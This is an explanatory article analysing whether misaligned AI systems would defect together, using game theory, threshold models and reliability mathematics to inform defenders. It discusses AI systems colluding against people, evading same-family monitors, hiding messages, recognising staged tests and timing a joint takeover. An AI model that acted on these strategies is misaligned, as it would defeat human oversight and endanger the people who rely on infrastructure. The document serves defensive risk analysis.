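# Would misaligned AI systems attack together or only in part, and which should defenders assume?

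## What coordinated defection by AI systems means

Coordinated defection by AI systems is a hypothetical event in which many AI systems turn against the people or organisations they work for, each choosing its targets, timing or tasks based on what the others will do. The concern arises because a leading model is expensive to train but cheap to copy, so a handful of developers run the same few models as very large numbers of copies, called instances. Customers use these instances in software, finance, logistics and defence, while use in power grids is at an earlier stage. Models that share a developer, a training method and much of their training data form a model family. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Every instance of a model has the same training, so one misaligned model could be doing a great many jobs at once.

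If misaligned AI instances attacked, they might all follow one plan, as a single attacker would, or they might pursue different goals, act at different times and make mistakes. Defenders have to prepare before they know which will happen, and each case calls for different preparations.

### The setting in 2026

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, expected many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited human direction) to run on a small number of similar models and share their flaws. The US Department of Defense is a large example. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its roughly 3 million personnel had used its AI portal, and about half a million used it nearly every day, according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. Staff had built 100,000 agents there by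 April, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Those agents very probably ran on one model family, Google's Gemini. It was the first family on the portal, ChatGPT and Grok arrived only in August, and the agent-building tool that Kelly (2026) announced in March, in *Gemini for Government*, is part of Google's product.

They do unclassified work, much of it clerical, and are not weapons. US Army Cyber Command, however, is building what its commander calls an "agent workforce" to run, defend and attack networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes the commander as saying that a human remains in the loop for all of this work so far.

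In finance, too, AI is widely used but has little authority to act. Nearly nine in ten significant euro-area banks use generative AI, but only 5% of asset managers in a 2026 survey let AI make investment recommendations or trades with full or partial autonomy. Both figures come from Christine Lagarde of the European Central Bank, in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. Power and logistics are at an even earlier stage. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes a research system of AI agents for grid operators, and the US Defense Logistics Agency, which supports at least $55 billion of supply-chain activity a year, is still preparing its data for AI, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). If AI systems defected en masse today, most of them would therefore be in advisory or supervised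 roles. The question matters because those roles are changing. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee thinks AI risks in finance are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deploy more advanced systems.

### Defection, correlation and coordination

An AI system defects when it deliberately acts against the people or organisation it works for. For example, a plant controller defects if it shuts a valve to serve a goal of its own, but not if it malfunctions because a sensor misread the pressure, or if a human intruder has taken it over. Operators may need some hours to tell an intrusion from defection.

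Suppose ten power plants all run the same AI controller. In one case, the vendor sends out a bad update and all ten plants shut down overnight. In another, the ten controllers choose the same hour to shut their plants down, such as the evening peak of a January cold snap. The failures are correlated in both cases, meaning that learning one controller has failed makes it more likely that the others have. Correlation alone can greatly increase the chance that all ten fail together. If each controller has a 1% chance of failing in a given week and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail that week is one in 10<sup>20</sup>. If every failure comes from a shared update, the chance is one in a hundred, even though each controller is as reliable as before.

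AI systems coordinate when each one's choice of action depends on what it expects the others to do. In principle, one can test for this by changing what one controller expects the other nine to do. After the bad update, the controller trips whatever it expects, whereas a coordinating controller might hold back if it expected to act alone. It will often be impossible to tell from the record of the event which of these happened. Hammond and colleagues note that correlated decisions are necessary for agents to work together but not sufficient, because the correlation can come from a common cause as well as from communication.

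In correlated defection, many systems defect at about the same time for a shared reason, with or without a plan. Ten copies of one model might read the same news, each conclude that their operators can no longer switch them off, and act that evening without communicating. Financial regulators already worry about a milder version of this problem. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that reliance on AI models in trading could produce herd-like behaviour, as CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reported. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said in *Agents of change*, a speech of June 2026, that the danger grows if the agents' objectives drift from the ones their makers set.

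AI systems can also coordinate without exchanging messages, by responding to each other's actions. Assad and colleagues found that when German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms that adjusted to data such as competitors' prices, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing sellers. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude.

The petrol case falls under one of three kinds of failure among AI agents that the same report distinguishes by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to coordinate their actions. Conflict occurs when agents with different but overlapping objectives end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the rest. Collusion is cooperation that people did not want. Most discussion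 of AI agents treats miscoordination and conflict as problems to solve, but for someone defending a power grid against defecting AI systems, collusion among the systems is the danger and any miscoordination or conflict among them is a form of protection.

### Five cases, from independent faults to an optimal attack

The possibilities form a scale, according to how tightly the systems' harmful actions fit together.

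| Case | What links the systems | The ten controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | Nothing | One trips in March on a worn sensor, another in June on a coding slip |
| Common-cause failure | One shared fault or trigger | A bad update trips all ten overnight |
| Spreading behaviour | The output of one system is the input of the next | One corrupted controller passes bad instructions to its neighbours, and they pass them on |
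| Joint plan, imperfectly executed | Each acts on what it expects of the others | Ten mean to trip at 18:00; six do, and one of those goes an hour early |
| Optimal joint attack | One plan, chosen for maximum damage and carried out in full | The ten trip in whatever order and at whatever minute hurts the grid most |

The ranking corresponds only loosely to harm. For example, a bad update that disables all ten plants may well do more damage than a plot partly carried out at six of them.

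Common-cause failure can happen without any AI system misbehaving. In June 2026, a US export-control directive covering two advanced models led their provider to suspend access, and Europe abruptly lost both, as Lagarde recounted in the speech covered by The Brussels Times. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports European Central Bank research finding that the same AI technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks.

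Behaviour that spreads between AI systems reaches them over time rather than all at once. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gu and colleagues put one doctored image into a simulated network of up to a million AI agents. Instructions hidden in the image passed from agent to agent through their ordinary exchanges. They spread fast, because the number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size, so doubling the network added a roughly constant delay. But the instructions still had to travel along connections, which defenders can cut. By contrast, if ten systems receive the same faulty update, the fault is already in all of them when the trouble starts.

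### What separates a real plot from the worst case

Under the worst-case assumption, defenders plan as if all the defecting systems were one attacker that picks the most damaging feasible combination of actions. This sets an upper bound on the harm those systems could do with the access they have. The dispute is over how far below that bound a real attempt would fall. Partial coordination means joint action that falls short of the bound, which could happen for four main reasons.

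Imperfect coordination is the simplest case. Systems with the same goal may still fail to agree on a time or a target. In a small driving experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 model on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling left, then placed both in the same traffic. Although both models had the same aim, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. However, the experiment used old models and deliberately gave them conflicting conventions, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Copies of a single model would also start with the same conventions, so miscoordination may give defenders little protection within one model family.

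Differing goals could be a more lasting obstacle to coordination than poor communication. Two misaligned systems may want different things. A trading system that wants to accumulate money, for example, has reasons to keep the power on even if the systems controlling the power plants want to shut it off. Better communication does not remove such a disagreement, and Hammond and colleagues make the same point when they contrast miscoordination with conflict, which may get worse as capabilities improve. But capable systems can also bargain, and a bargain between them would bring them closer to the worst case, a coordinated attack.

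Coordinated defection can also fail if defenders detect an early mover, meaning a system that defects before enough others are ready to join. If one controller trips at 17:00 and the engineers work out why, they can take the other nine offline before 18:00. This protection depends on people recognising what they have seen and being willing to act on it, which could be expensive if a whole industry relies on the system.

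The last reason is noisy execution. A system may join the plan at the agreed time and still fail because a breaker sticks, a human operator overrides the command, or the plan relied on mistaken assumptions about the grid. Even a single attacker whose parts all obeyed it would face such errors, so they can occur when every system is willing to attack and acts on time.

### Where the question came from

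Two arguments put large-scale defection on the agenda, and they start from different points on the scale.

In *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) offers an alternative to the stock image of one malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. The essay's second half concerns systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and these systems will perform well because that is how they gain influence. They would look useful and harmless for a long time, apart from occasional scandals, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and runs. Eventually society would depend on automation so heavily that it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". At that point the systems' incentives would change, and they would care more about their position after a catastrophe than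 about staying on good terms with human institutions.

Christiano expected the break to come during a war, a natural disaster, a serious cyberattack or some similar strain. A few automated systems go wrong in response to a local shock. Their failure enlarges the shock, which puts more systems in conditions unlike anything in their training, and those fail too. Frightened people make matters worse. The story assumes broad deployment, influence-seeking systems that nobody managed to weed out, and so much dependence on AI that people cannot recover when it fails, but it does not assume a joint plan. On the scale above, it mixes common-cause failure with spreading behaviour. It also has a strategic element, since whether people can recover depends on how many systems fail together. Early movers may not provide enough warning, because, as Christiano cautioned, people who deal well with small failures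 may never get a medium-sized one that would prompt a serious response.

Some early readers expected tighter coordination. In the comments, Wei Dai suggested that AI systems might merge their goals and so avoid the coordination problems that hamper human organisations, and that a whole economy could end up under one AI. That AI would literally be the optimal joint attacker. But Dai added that systems whose goals do not fit a clean numerical scale might find it harder to coordinate.

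The other argument dates from 2022 and concerns whether AI systems could defeat humanity outright. It assumes that systems with roughly human skills coordinate to do so, for whatever reason. The computing power that trained the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, and those copies could earn money to pay for more. A balance of power between rival companies or states would not help, since the rivals' AI systems would be on the same side. All of this depends on the systems coordinating, and the argument gives no reason to think they would, so someone could accept the numbers and still doubt that systems with different owners and different training would ever act together. The argument also assumes that the systems mostly wait until they can win, and that scattered incidents before then do not lead people to stop using AI.

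The subject stopped being wholly hypothetical in 2026, when rogue OpenAI agents were involved in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) mentions the breach among the reasons for regulators' unease.

### The two decisions that depend on the answer

One decision is which infrastructure to harden so that attacks or faults cause less damage. Suppose the owner of the ten plants can afford to fit manual overrides at three. If independent faults are the main danger, the overrides belong at the plants that break down most often. If the main danger is an optimal joint attack, they belong at the plants whose simultaneous loss would bring down the grid, even if those plants have never broken down. If the most likely problem is a bad update, the owner might do better to install updates at one plant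 at a time and not buy the overrides.

The other decision is which roles to give AI. The owner of an eleventh plant has to choose between the controller that the other ten already use, a controller from another family, and human operators. The owner also has to decide whether the software that monitors the controllers for signs of defection may come from the same family as the controllers. Such a monitor would be useless during a defection if instances of one family reliably act together, but it may be worth having if they often abstain, disagree or expose each other. In that case, going without one would make a defection harder to detect.

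## Theory: when misaligned AI systems would join a common attack

If one of the ten plant controllers trips its plant alone, the engineers will probably switch that controller off and carry on. If all ten trip their plants together, the engineers may be unable to respond. A misaligned controller's best choice therefore depends on what the other nine will do, and most of the theory of coordinated defection follows from that.

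### Two stable outcomes

Christiano's talk to AI researchers, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, gives a more strategic version of the story in his 2019 essay. He pictures a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. Few people understand the details, so AI systems also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. One badly behaved system is not much of a threat, because the others would oppose it or alert people. The danger comes if the systems that do the monitoring also want people out of the way.

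Suppose misaligned AI systems would be willing to join a common attack. While a takeover is impossible, every system would lose by attacking, so they all behave well. Once a joint attack could work, attacking makes sense for each system if and only if enough of the others attack too. This creates two equilibria, situations in which no system would do better by changing only its own choice. In one, every system stays loyal because it expects the rest to stay loyal. In the other, every system expects the rest to attack, so it has no reason to fear them and attacks too. Christiano compares this to a revolt or a coup. Army officers who despise their president may obey for twenty years because each expects the others to obey, then stop within an afternoon once that expectation changes.

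If this is right, a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence of alignment, since misaligned systems in the quiet equilibrium would have the same record. Christiano called his conclusions speculative and put their probability in the tens of percent. He also thought people would probably have been fine if every deep-learning system in use at the time of the talk had turned on them at once.

### What could tip the balance

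An outside shock, such as a war, is the simplest way for the systems to move from the quiet equilibrium to the one where they attack. A war makes it harder for people to notice trouble and intervene, and it provides cover for strange behaviour. Every system can see that a war has started, so many of them can switch at the same time without communicating.

A cascade is slower. It starts when a few systems judge that an attack would probably succeed and begin to misbehave. This makes the world stranger and human control look shakier, which persuades more systems to join, each breaking the part of the world it runs. Systems might also signal to each other, since one that believes the moment has come has a reason to tell the others, as a plotter in a human revolt would.

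How easily a common attack starts depends on how many systems a takeover requires. If it requires nearly all of them, the equilibrium in which none attacks is stable, because a rebellion by a few would not show the others that an attack could succeed. If a few systems are enough, a small rebellion may persuade the others that it is time to join.

Christiano said that whether trouble first appears in one place, such as a single country, depends on what the systems want. A system that only wants to control its own computer for thirty seconds will take the chance when it gets one, causing a small, visible failure that people can learn from. But developers will then be tempted to train that behaviour away, and the system may learn that small attacks fail rather than that attacks are wrong. After a few rounds, the small failures could stop while the motive survives, so a year without incidents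 would be hard to interpret.

### A rule for joining

A simple calculation shows how confident a system would have to be. Let G be what it gains by joining an attack that succeeds, and L what it loses by joining one that fails, both compared with staying out. Let p be the probability that enough others join. The expected value of joining is

pG − (1 − p)L

and this is above zero when

p > L/(G + L).

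With G = 1 and L = 4, the threshold is 4/5, so a system that stands to lose four times what it could gain should attack only if it is more than 80% sure that the others will too.

The threshold varies widely with circumstances. A system that expects its developer to replace it next month has little to lose, and if L falls to 0.25, it needs to be only 20% sure. Free-riding raises the threshold. If a system would enjoy three quarters of the benefits of a successful attack without taking part, joining adds only 0.25, and with L still at 4 the threshold rises to about 0.94.

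Developers can also discourage attacks by staging false opportunities and seeing which systems take them. If a system thinks there is a 25% chance that an opportunity is a test, p cannot exceed 0.75, so with a threshold of 0.8 it should not attack, however sure it is that the others would join. This works only while systems cannot tell tests from real opportunities.

Small changes in what systems expect of each other can decide whether they attack. Suppose an attack on the grid needs six of the ten controllers, so a controller that joins needs at least five of the other nine to join too. If it gives each of them an independent 60% chance of joining, p is about 0.73 and it stays out. At 70%, p is about 0.90 and it joins. The other nine are making the same estimate about it, so both equilibria can sustain themselves.

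The rule assumes that systems weigh gains and losses in this way and that one more attacker does not change the attack's chance of success. Real models may not decide this way at all, so the numbers are best used to judge whether each factor makes a system more or less likely to join.

### When systems have different thresholds

So far every controller has had the same threshold. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), uses an imaginary riot to show that a group of people with different thresholds can behave quite differently. In his model, a person's threshold is the share of the crowd that must already be rioting before that person joins. It comes from the same weighing of costs and benefits, but it is based on how many people have visibly acted, whereas p measures a belief about what others will do.

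Suppose each person in a crowd of a hundred has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts rioting, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all hundred. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still riots but nobody joins. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as law-abiding people watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds differ by only one person.

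In general, if r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or less, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The riot stops growing when F(r) = r, meaning that the share of people whose thresholds have been met equals the share already rioting. A small change in the spread of thresholds can greatly change the size of the riot. Granovetter considered a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a fixed average of 25. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2. The outcome also depends on who happens to be in the crowd. If crowds of 100 gather at random in a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common, about half of them will produce one rioter or none.

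A safety test that measures how willing the average AI system is to defect could therefore fail to predict how many would join an attack. Two power companies might run nearly the same mix of AI controllers and see very different numbers of them defect.

One missing link can stop a plot among AI systems, but the plot may be less fragile than this suggests, because someone who joins by mistake can restart it. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) models people who occasionally make mistakes, joining when they should have waited or dropping out when they should have stayed. When thresholds followed a bell curve at the critical spread and nobody made mistakes, only a quarter of cascades reached nearly everyone. With an average error rate of about 3%, cascades reached everyone within about 25 steps, and within about 10 steps in groups of a thousand. Groups of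 ten stayed unpredictable. Larger groups make more mistakes in total, so a stalled cascade is more likely to restart in them.

So the errors of a large population of AI systems could start an attack as well as spoil one, but starting one depends on thresholds being fairly low. Under Macy and Evtushenko's formula, a person who needs to see 25% of the crowd rioting has about a 0.7% chance of starting to riot alone at any given step, compared with about one in nine million for a person who needs to see 80%. The model also has no police, whereas plant operators can switch off a controller that moves early.

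Copies of one AI model fit the riot analogy badly because they may well share the same threshold for joining. If a hundred people will each act only after someone else has, nobody starts. A cascade among copies could fail to start in the same way, but a signal they all see could still prompt them to act together.

### When systems cannot see what the others know

Unlike rioters, who can count the people around them, misaligned AI systems might have to guess both how strong human control is and what the other systems believe about it. Economists have studied this problem as "global games", in which each player gets a slightly different private signal about the situation.

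The classic case is an attack on a currency, which succeeds only if enough speculators sell. If everyone knows exactly how strong the currency is, and knows that everyone else knows, then either an attack or calm can be self-fulfilling. Morris and Shin, in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, showed that a little noise in each speculator's information leaves only one equilibrium. Speculators who see a very strong currency will not attack whatever the others do. Those who see a slightly weaker one realise that some of the others probably see a very strong one and will hold back, so they hold back too. The same reasoning then applies to those who see a currency that is weaker still. It also runs upwards from speculators who see a currency so weak that they would attack alone. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, and speculators attack only if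 the currency looks weaker than that.

The cutoff is easy to work out when the noise is very small. As Morris and Shin, in *Global Games*, explain, players then behave as if they had "diffuse" beliefs about what others will do. At the cutoff, a player treats every turnout from nobody to everybody as equally likely. If success needs a share s of the systems, the chance of reaching it is 1 − s. Putting this into the joining rule, systems attack only if

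s < G/(G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 4, that is 0.2. Ten controllers would attack only if about two of them were enough to bring down the grid. Without the private noise, an attack that needed nine could also have been an equilibrium.

This result is reassuring, and it suggests what defenders can do. In the currency model, the outcome depends on the amount of speculative money in circulation and the cost of trading. For AI, the nearest equivalents are the number of systems with dangerous access and what a system loses if its attempt fails.

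But this result relies on private differences in information, and ten copies reading the same news may have almost none. A defender's own actions can also undo it. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006) found in *Signaling in a Global Game* that policy interventions carry information, which brings back several equilibria. For example, an operator who rushes to fit manual overrides may reveal how weak the old defences were. In *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change*, by the same three researchers, players learn over many periods, and several equilibria can return even under assumptions that allow only one when everybody moves once. Private uncertainty probably protects best against systems that come from different developers, see different data and get one chance to act.

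### The case for near-perfect coordination

The coup analogy fits copies of the same AI model worst. A colonel planning a coup has to sound out other officers, any of whom may go to the president. A copy might not need to ask. If ten copies get the same input and reason in the same way, each can take its own decision as good evidence of what the other nine will decide. For a copy that is about to join, p is then close to 1, which exceeds a threshold of 0.8 or even 0.95. The risk of failure might also deter copies less than it deters colonels. If a copy cares about some result in the world and not about its own survival, its deletion matters little to it so long as other copies carry on, though it would lose much more if people retired the whole model.

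The argument that copies of one model would act together has several weaknesses. Copies in real jobs get different inputs. One controller may have a full night crew at its plant while another has an empty building. Running the same model also does not guarantee having the same goals. Christiano's cascade includes systems that each try to grab their own reward channel, and two copies with that aim would be rivals. Each copy must also treat its own choice as evidence about what the others will choose, and one that regards their choices as already fixed would have to guess them. Finally, copying also helps defenders, because a developer can put a thousand instances in a staged crisis and see what they do.

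A broader argument covers systems that want different things. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) considered twenty superintelligences, meaning systems far more capable than people in nearly every field. He thought the obvious equilibrium was that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

The reasoning is that different goals are rarely opposite goals. Suppose two systems each value winning control of everything at 1, and value both a rival's victory and being shut down by people at 0. If they remove people and then toss a coin for control, each expects 0.5, which is better than the 0 it gets from being shut down. They would be indifferent between the two outcomes only if each disliked its rival's victory as much as it valued its own, because payoffs of 1 and −1 would make the coin toss worth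 0. Developers do not know how to give two systems exactly opposite goals, so setting one misaligned system to watch another may not stop them from cooperating.

Critics answer that this shows only that some alliance is worthwhile. One of the systems could just as well side with people against the other. An alliance between misaligned systems would also be temporary, since each would turn on its partner once it was strong enough. A system that expects to lose that later fight has less reason to join. If the whole prize is worth 2, a system that expects half of it has G = 1 and, with L = 4, a threshold of 0.8. One that expects only a tenth has G = 0.2 and a threshold of about 0.95.

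Yudkowsky argues that advanced systems could solve the problem of trust by making binding promises. In one of his examples, a system with the hidden goal of making staples designs tiny machines, and a system with the hidden goal of making paperclips checks the designs. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves them. If the checker can examine the designer's reasoning and confirm that the commitment is real, it has a motive to approve. People cannot examine either system in this way, so neither system can make a credible deal with them. The two systems could also merge their goals, as Wei Dai suggested, by building a joint successor and handing everything over to it.

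A weaker version of the argument doesn't depend on any of this. Powerful parties often combine against weaker ones because they talk to each other more. Suppose a tribe tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other, but their envoys meet every week and share a diplomatic language, while the tribe gets only an occasional audience. The powers find out about the tribe's schemes, and each can offer the other a better deal than the tribe can. AI systems that exchange thousands of messages for every one their supervisors read would have a similar advantage. The history doesn't fit the analogy neatly, though, because colonial powers constantly fought each other, and some Native American peoples did much better than others, partly because of whom they chose as allies.

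### The case for weak coordination

An opposing view is that designers can make collusion among AI systems easy or hard. According to a 2022 argument along these lines, collusion is easier among a few similar systems that communicate freely, interact repeatedly and can watch what the others do, and when the plot can survive some of them refusing. It is harder among many different systems with opposed tasks and narrow channels of communication, especially if each makes a single decision without remembering earlier ones and any refusal would wreck the plot.

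The second set of conditions is also good engineering. Someone who wants reliable answers from AI would have several different systems propose them and others look for faults, and would show each system only what its task required. Designers could also deny the systems a shared clock, which makes simultaneous action difficult. They could rerun a system from a saved state to see whether it gives the same answer under other conditions. The claim is only that some arrangements of superintelligent systems would resist collusion, so finding one that fails does not refute it. In this argument, copies are a special case, and for some purposes designers should count any number of them as one source.

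One reply is that narrow channels are hard to maintain on the internet, where much of the money is. Another is that most large models train on much the same text, so models from different companies differ less than one might expect. Having more AI systems also does not always help the defender. Dictators have often purged their inner circles to keep them small, because a rebel finds allies more easily in a large one.

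The argument also fits some jobs better than others, because it concerns systems that answer questions, which can start afresh each time. A plant controller has to run for months, remember what happened and keep accurate time. It also has to measure the grid's frequency, which is nearly the same at every connected plant and dips when a large generator trips. Ten controllers with no network link would still have synchronized clocks and a crude way to detect that one of them had tripped a large generator. Systems are easier to isolate from one another where AI only gives advice, as it mostly does in finance today.

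Bargaining is another obstacle, and greater intelligence may not remove it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* gives the example of two friends who want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If each insists, they both end up alone. AI systems dividing the gains from an attack could get stuck in the same way if one thinks the fair division is whichever gives the largest total and another thinks it is equal shares. A system might refuse an offer even when it knows that refusal means war, because it has committed to rejecting unfair offers so that others cannot exploit it.

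Systems may also begin with different assumptions about each other. For example, one might make a threat it means to carry out, while the other takes it for a bluff. They could try to agree on a method for settling such disputes, but each method favours one side, so they would have to bargain over which to use. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects these problems to be worse between systems from different developers, because each system will have learned to deal with partners like those it met in training. It points to similar differences among people. In experiments where one person proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, Western students offered 42–48% of the money on average. Across fifteen small-scale societies, the average offer ranged from 25% to 57%.

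There are decent arguments that misaligned systems could coordinate even if they disagree about how to divide the gains. If one system moves first or makes a credible commitment, the other does best to follow, just as a person who wants company will join a friend who is already at a Bach concert, even if they would have preferred a different one. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced systems might also reason their way to a rule that all can accept, though this isn't guaranteed. Or they could attack first and argue about the division afterwards. Copies with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) have less to settle because they start with the same notion of fairness. Separately trained models can end up with incompatible rules, even when they share a training procedure, if their training starts from different random numbers.

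Bargaining failure may prevent an attack if it happens beforehand, but after an attack it could leave people in the middle of a war between AI systems. That is the outcome that most worries the Center on Long-Term Risk.

Some systems may also be partly on the side of people. Developers try hard to make their models care about human interests, and it would be odd if twenty different systems all ended up wholly indifferent to them. A coalition of partly aligned systems could be stronger than a misaligned one, because its members would share some concern for people rather than perhaps only an enemy. The usual reply is that such a coalition might treat people better but still take control away from them.

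That reply matters for the long-term future but much less for the defence of a power grid, where one system that knows of the plan and warns the operators in time may be enough to stop an attack. Plotters risk such a warning each time they try to recruit another system, but copies that reach the same conclusion separately do not need to recruit. Informants are therefore most useful against plots that involve more than one model family.

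### Which arguments need superintelligence

Much of the theory applies to systems of roughly human ability, since human officers, rioters and speculators face the two equilibria too. A shock or a cascade requires only that systems notice what is happening around them. Copies can act alike without special insight, but to count on each other they would have to know that they are copies and where the others are working.

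Binding promises, by contrast, are hard for systems of human-level ability to make. Yudkowsky says that his example of the designer and the checker excludes human-level intelligences, which makes sense because the checker must predict what another system will do by examining its internals. Researchers still cannot do this reliably with neural networks. Systems of human-level ability could instead use reputation and threats, as human plotters do, but those are hard to establish when people can read the systems' logs and erase their memories. Knowing that a partner runs the same model is an easy, partial substitute for inspecting it, but only copies can use it.

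The claim that different AI systems would naturally unite against people is also weaker while the systems are no cleverer than their operators. It assumes that the systems can bargain only with each other. But people at this stage control the hardware and the training, and they can offer a system something in return for exposing a plot, though it would have to believe them. The systems still have the advantage of communicating faster, unless someone limits or records what they send.

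Keeping AI systems apart should work best when they are at about human level, because they are less able than more capable systems to hide messages in ordinary text or guess how distant systems are reasoning. Bargaining between systems could still fail at any level of capability.

The theory therefore comes closest to supporting the worst-case assumption for copies of one model in similar situations. It gives much less reason to expect systems from different families to attack together. If the ten controllers were split evenly between two families, an attack that needed six would need systems from both. Unless some shock led both families to act at once, the systems would have to find each other, exchange messages that people might read, and rely on promises that neither side could check.

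## Probability models of early movers and failed execution

A misaligned AI system may reveal the plot by attacking before the others are ready, or it may attack on time but fail at its part. Simple probability models show how much protection defenders can expect from each kind of failure. The inputs below are invented because nobody knows the real ones, but the models show which assumptions matter most.

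### The chance of a warning

Suppose n misaligned systems are waiting for an opportunity to attack together. While they wait, each has a probability e of moving early, and defenders catch any given early move with probability d. If the systems are independent of each other, the chance that defenders get at least one warning is

1 − (1 − ed)<sup>n</sup>

If 1,000 systems each have a 1% chance of moving early, and defenders have a 30% chance of catching each early move, the chance that they catch at least one is about 95%. On average, ten systems would move early and defenders would catch three of them. The result depends almost entirely on that average number of catches. If it fell from three to one, the chance of catching at least one would be 63%, and if it fell to 0.1, the chance would be about 10%.

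Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a formula of the same form for the chance that at least one of many queries draws a harmful output from a model. The probability varies by query, and much of the risk comes from a few queries where it is unusually high. They used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. They also forecast power-seeking actions. Behaviour too rare to show up in a small test can therefore occur at scale, and developers might be able to estimate e before releasing a model. However, the method assumes that test queries resemble real ones, which would not hold for a system that can recognise a staged opportunity.

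Human conspiracies offer a rough comparison. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models plots in which any member may leak independently, and estimates leak rates from three exposed scandals, including the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme. The lowest rate was about four leaks per million conspirators a year. At that rate, a plot can have only about 2,500 members to keep its risk of exposure over five years below 5%. The highest rate was sixty times greater. If these rates replace ed in the warning formula, 1,000 systems have between a 0.4% and a 22% chance of producing a warning in a year. Grimes chose assumptions that favoured the conspirators, so real people probably leak more, although studying only exposed plots biases the estimates upward. The 95% figure therefore depends heavily on the guess that three systems in a thousand will give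 themselves away.

The chance of an early move also depends on whether the systems act independently. Suppose that all 1,000 systems respond to a single trigger, such as a news report that convinces each of them that people have lost control, and that this trigger has a 1% chance of occurring too early. The chance of any early move is then only 1%, however many systems there are. In the other 99% of cases, defenders see nothing until the attack. In the 1% case, they see the whole group attack at once, which is a useful warning only if the attack fails.

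Copies of one model are the obvious candidates for a shared trigger. A company deploys such copies in Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), a story about an AI takeover. But systems with a shared cause of failure do not always fail at the same time. In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand gives the example of gas detectors in a room that becomes humid. The humidity makes every detector more likely to fail, but they normally fail at different times, perhaps far apart. A flaw in training could work the same way. If it raised each system's chance of moving early from 1% to 5% but left the timing random, defenders would almost certainly get a warning. Correlation removes that warning when it makes systems move, or hold back, at the same time.

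Defenders' failures can be correlated too. If one monitoring method watches all 1,000 systems, and has a 30% chance of catching every early move and a 70% chance of catching none, the chance of a warning falls from 95% to 30%, even though the systems act independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques on theoretical grounds and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of their weaknesses.

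### The beta-factor model

Most real cases will fall somewhere between full independence and a single trigger. Reliability engineers have the same problem with backup equipment, and they most often handle it with the beta-factor model. This splits a component's failure rate, λ, into an independent part and a common-cause part that disables every similar component at once:

λ = λ<sub>I</sub> + λ<sub>C</sub>

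β = λ<sub>C</sub>/λ

β is the share of failures that have a common cause. Equivalently, once one component has failed, β is the chance that the same cause has disabled all the others. As Rausand explains, engineers set it by expert judgement, from failure data or with a checklist. The checklist in IEC 61508, a safety standard, has about forty questions on matters such as physical separation and whether different people maintain the equipment. It gives values of 0.5–5% for the logic units that decide when to shut a process down, and 1–10% for sensors and for devices such as valves that carry out the decision.

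Even a small β can account for nearly all of the chance that every controller fails at once. If each of the ten plant controllers has a 1% chance of failing in a given week and β is 5%, all ten fail together about once in 2,000 weeks. If their failures were fully independent, this would happen once in 10<sup>20</sup> weeks.

For AI systems, β would be the share of defections whose cause makes every other instance defect at the same time. In the example with 1,000 systems, the chance of a warning is 78% if β is 50%, 26% if β is 90%, and 3% if β is 99%. With a million systems, the chance stays above 95% until β passes 99.9%. High correlation may therefore not hide a plot among very many systems unless each is also very unlikely to move early on its own.

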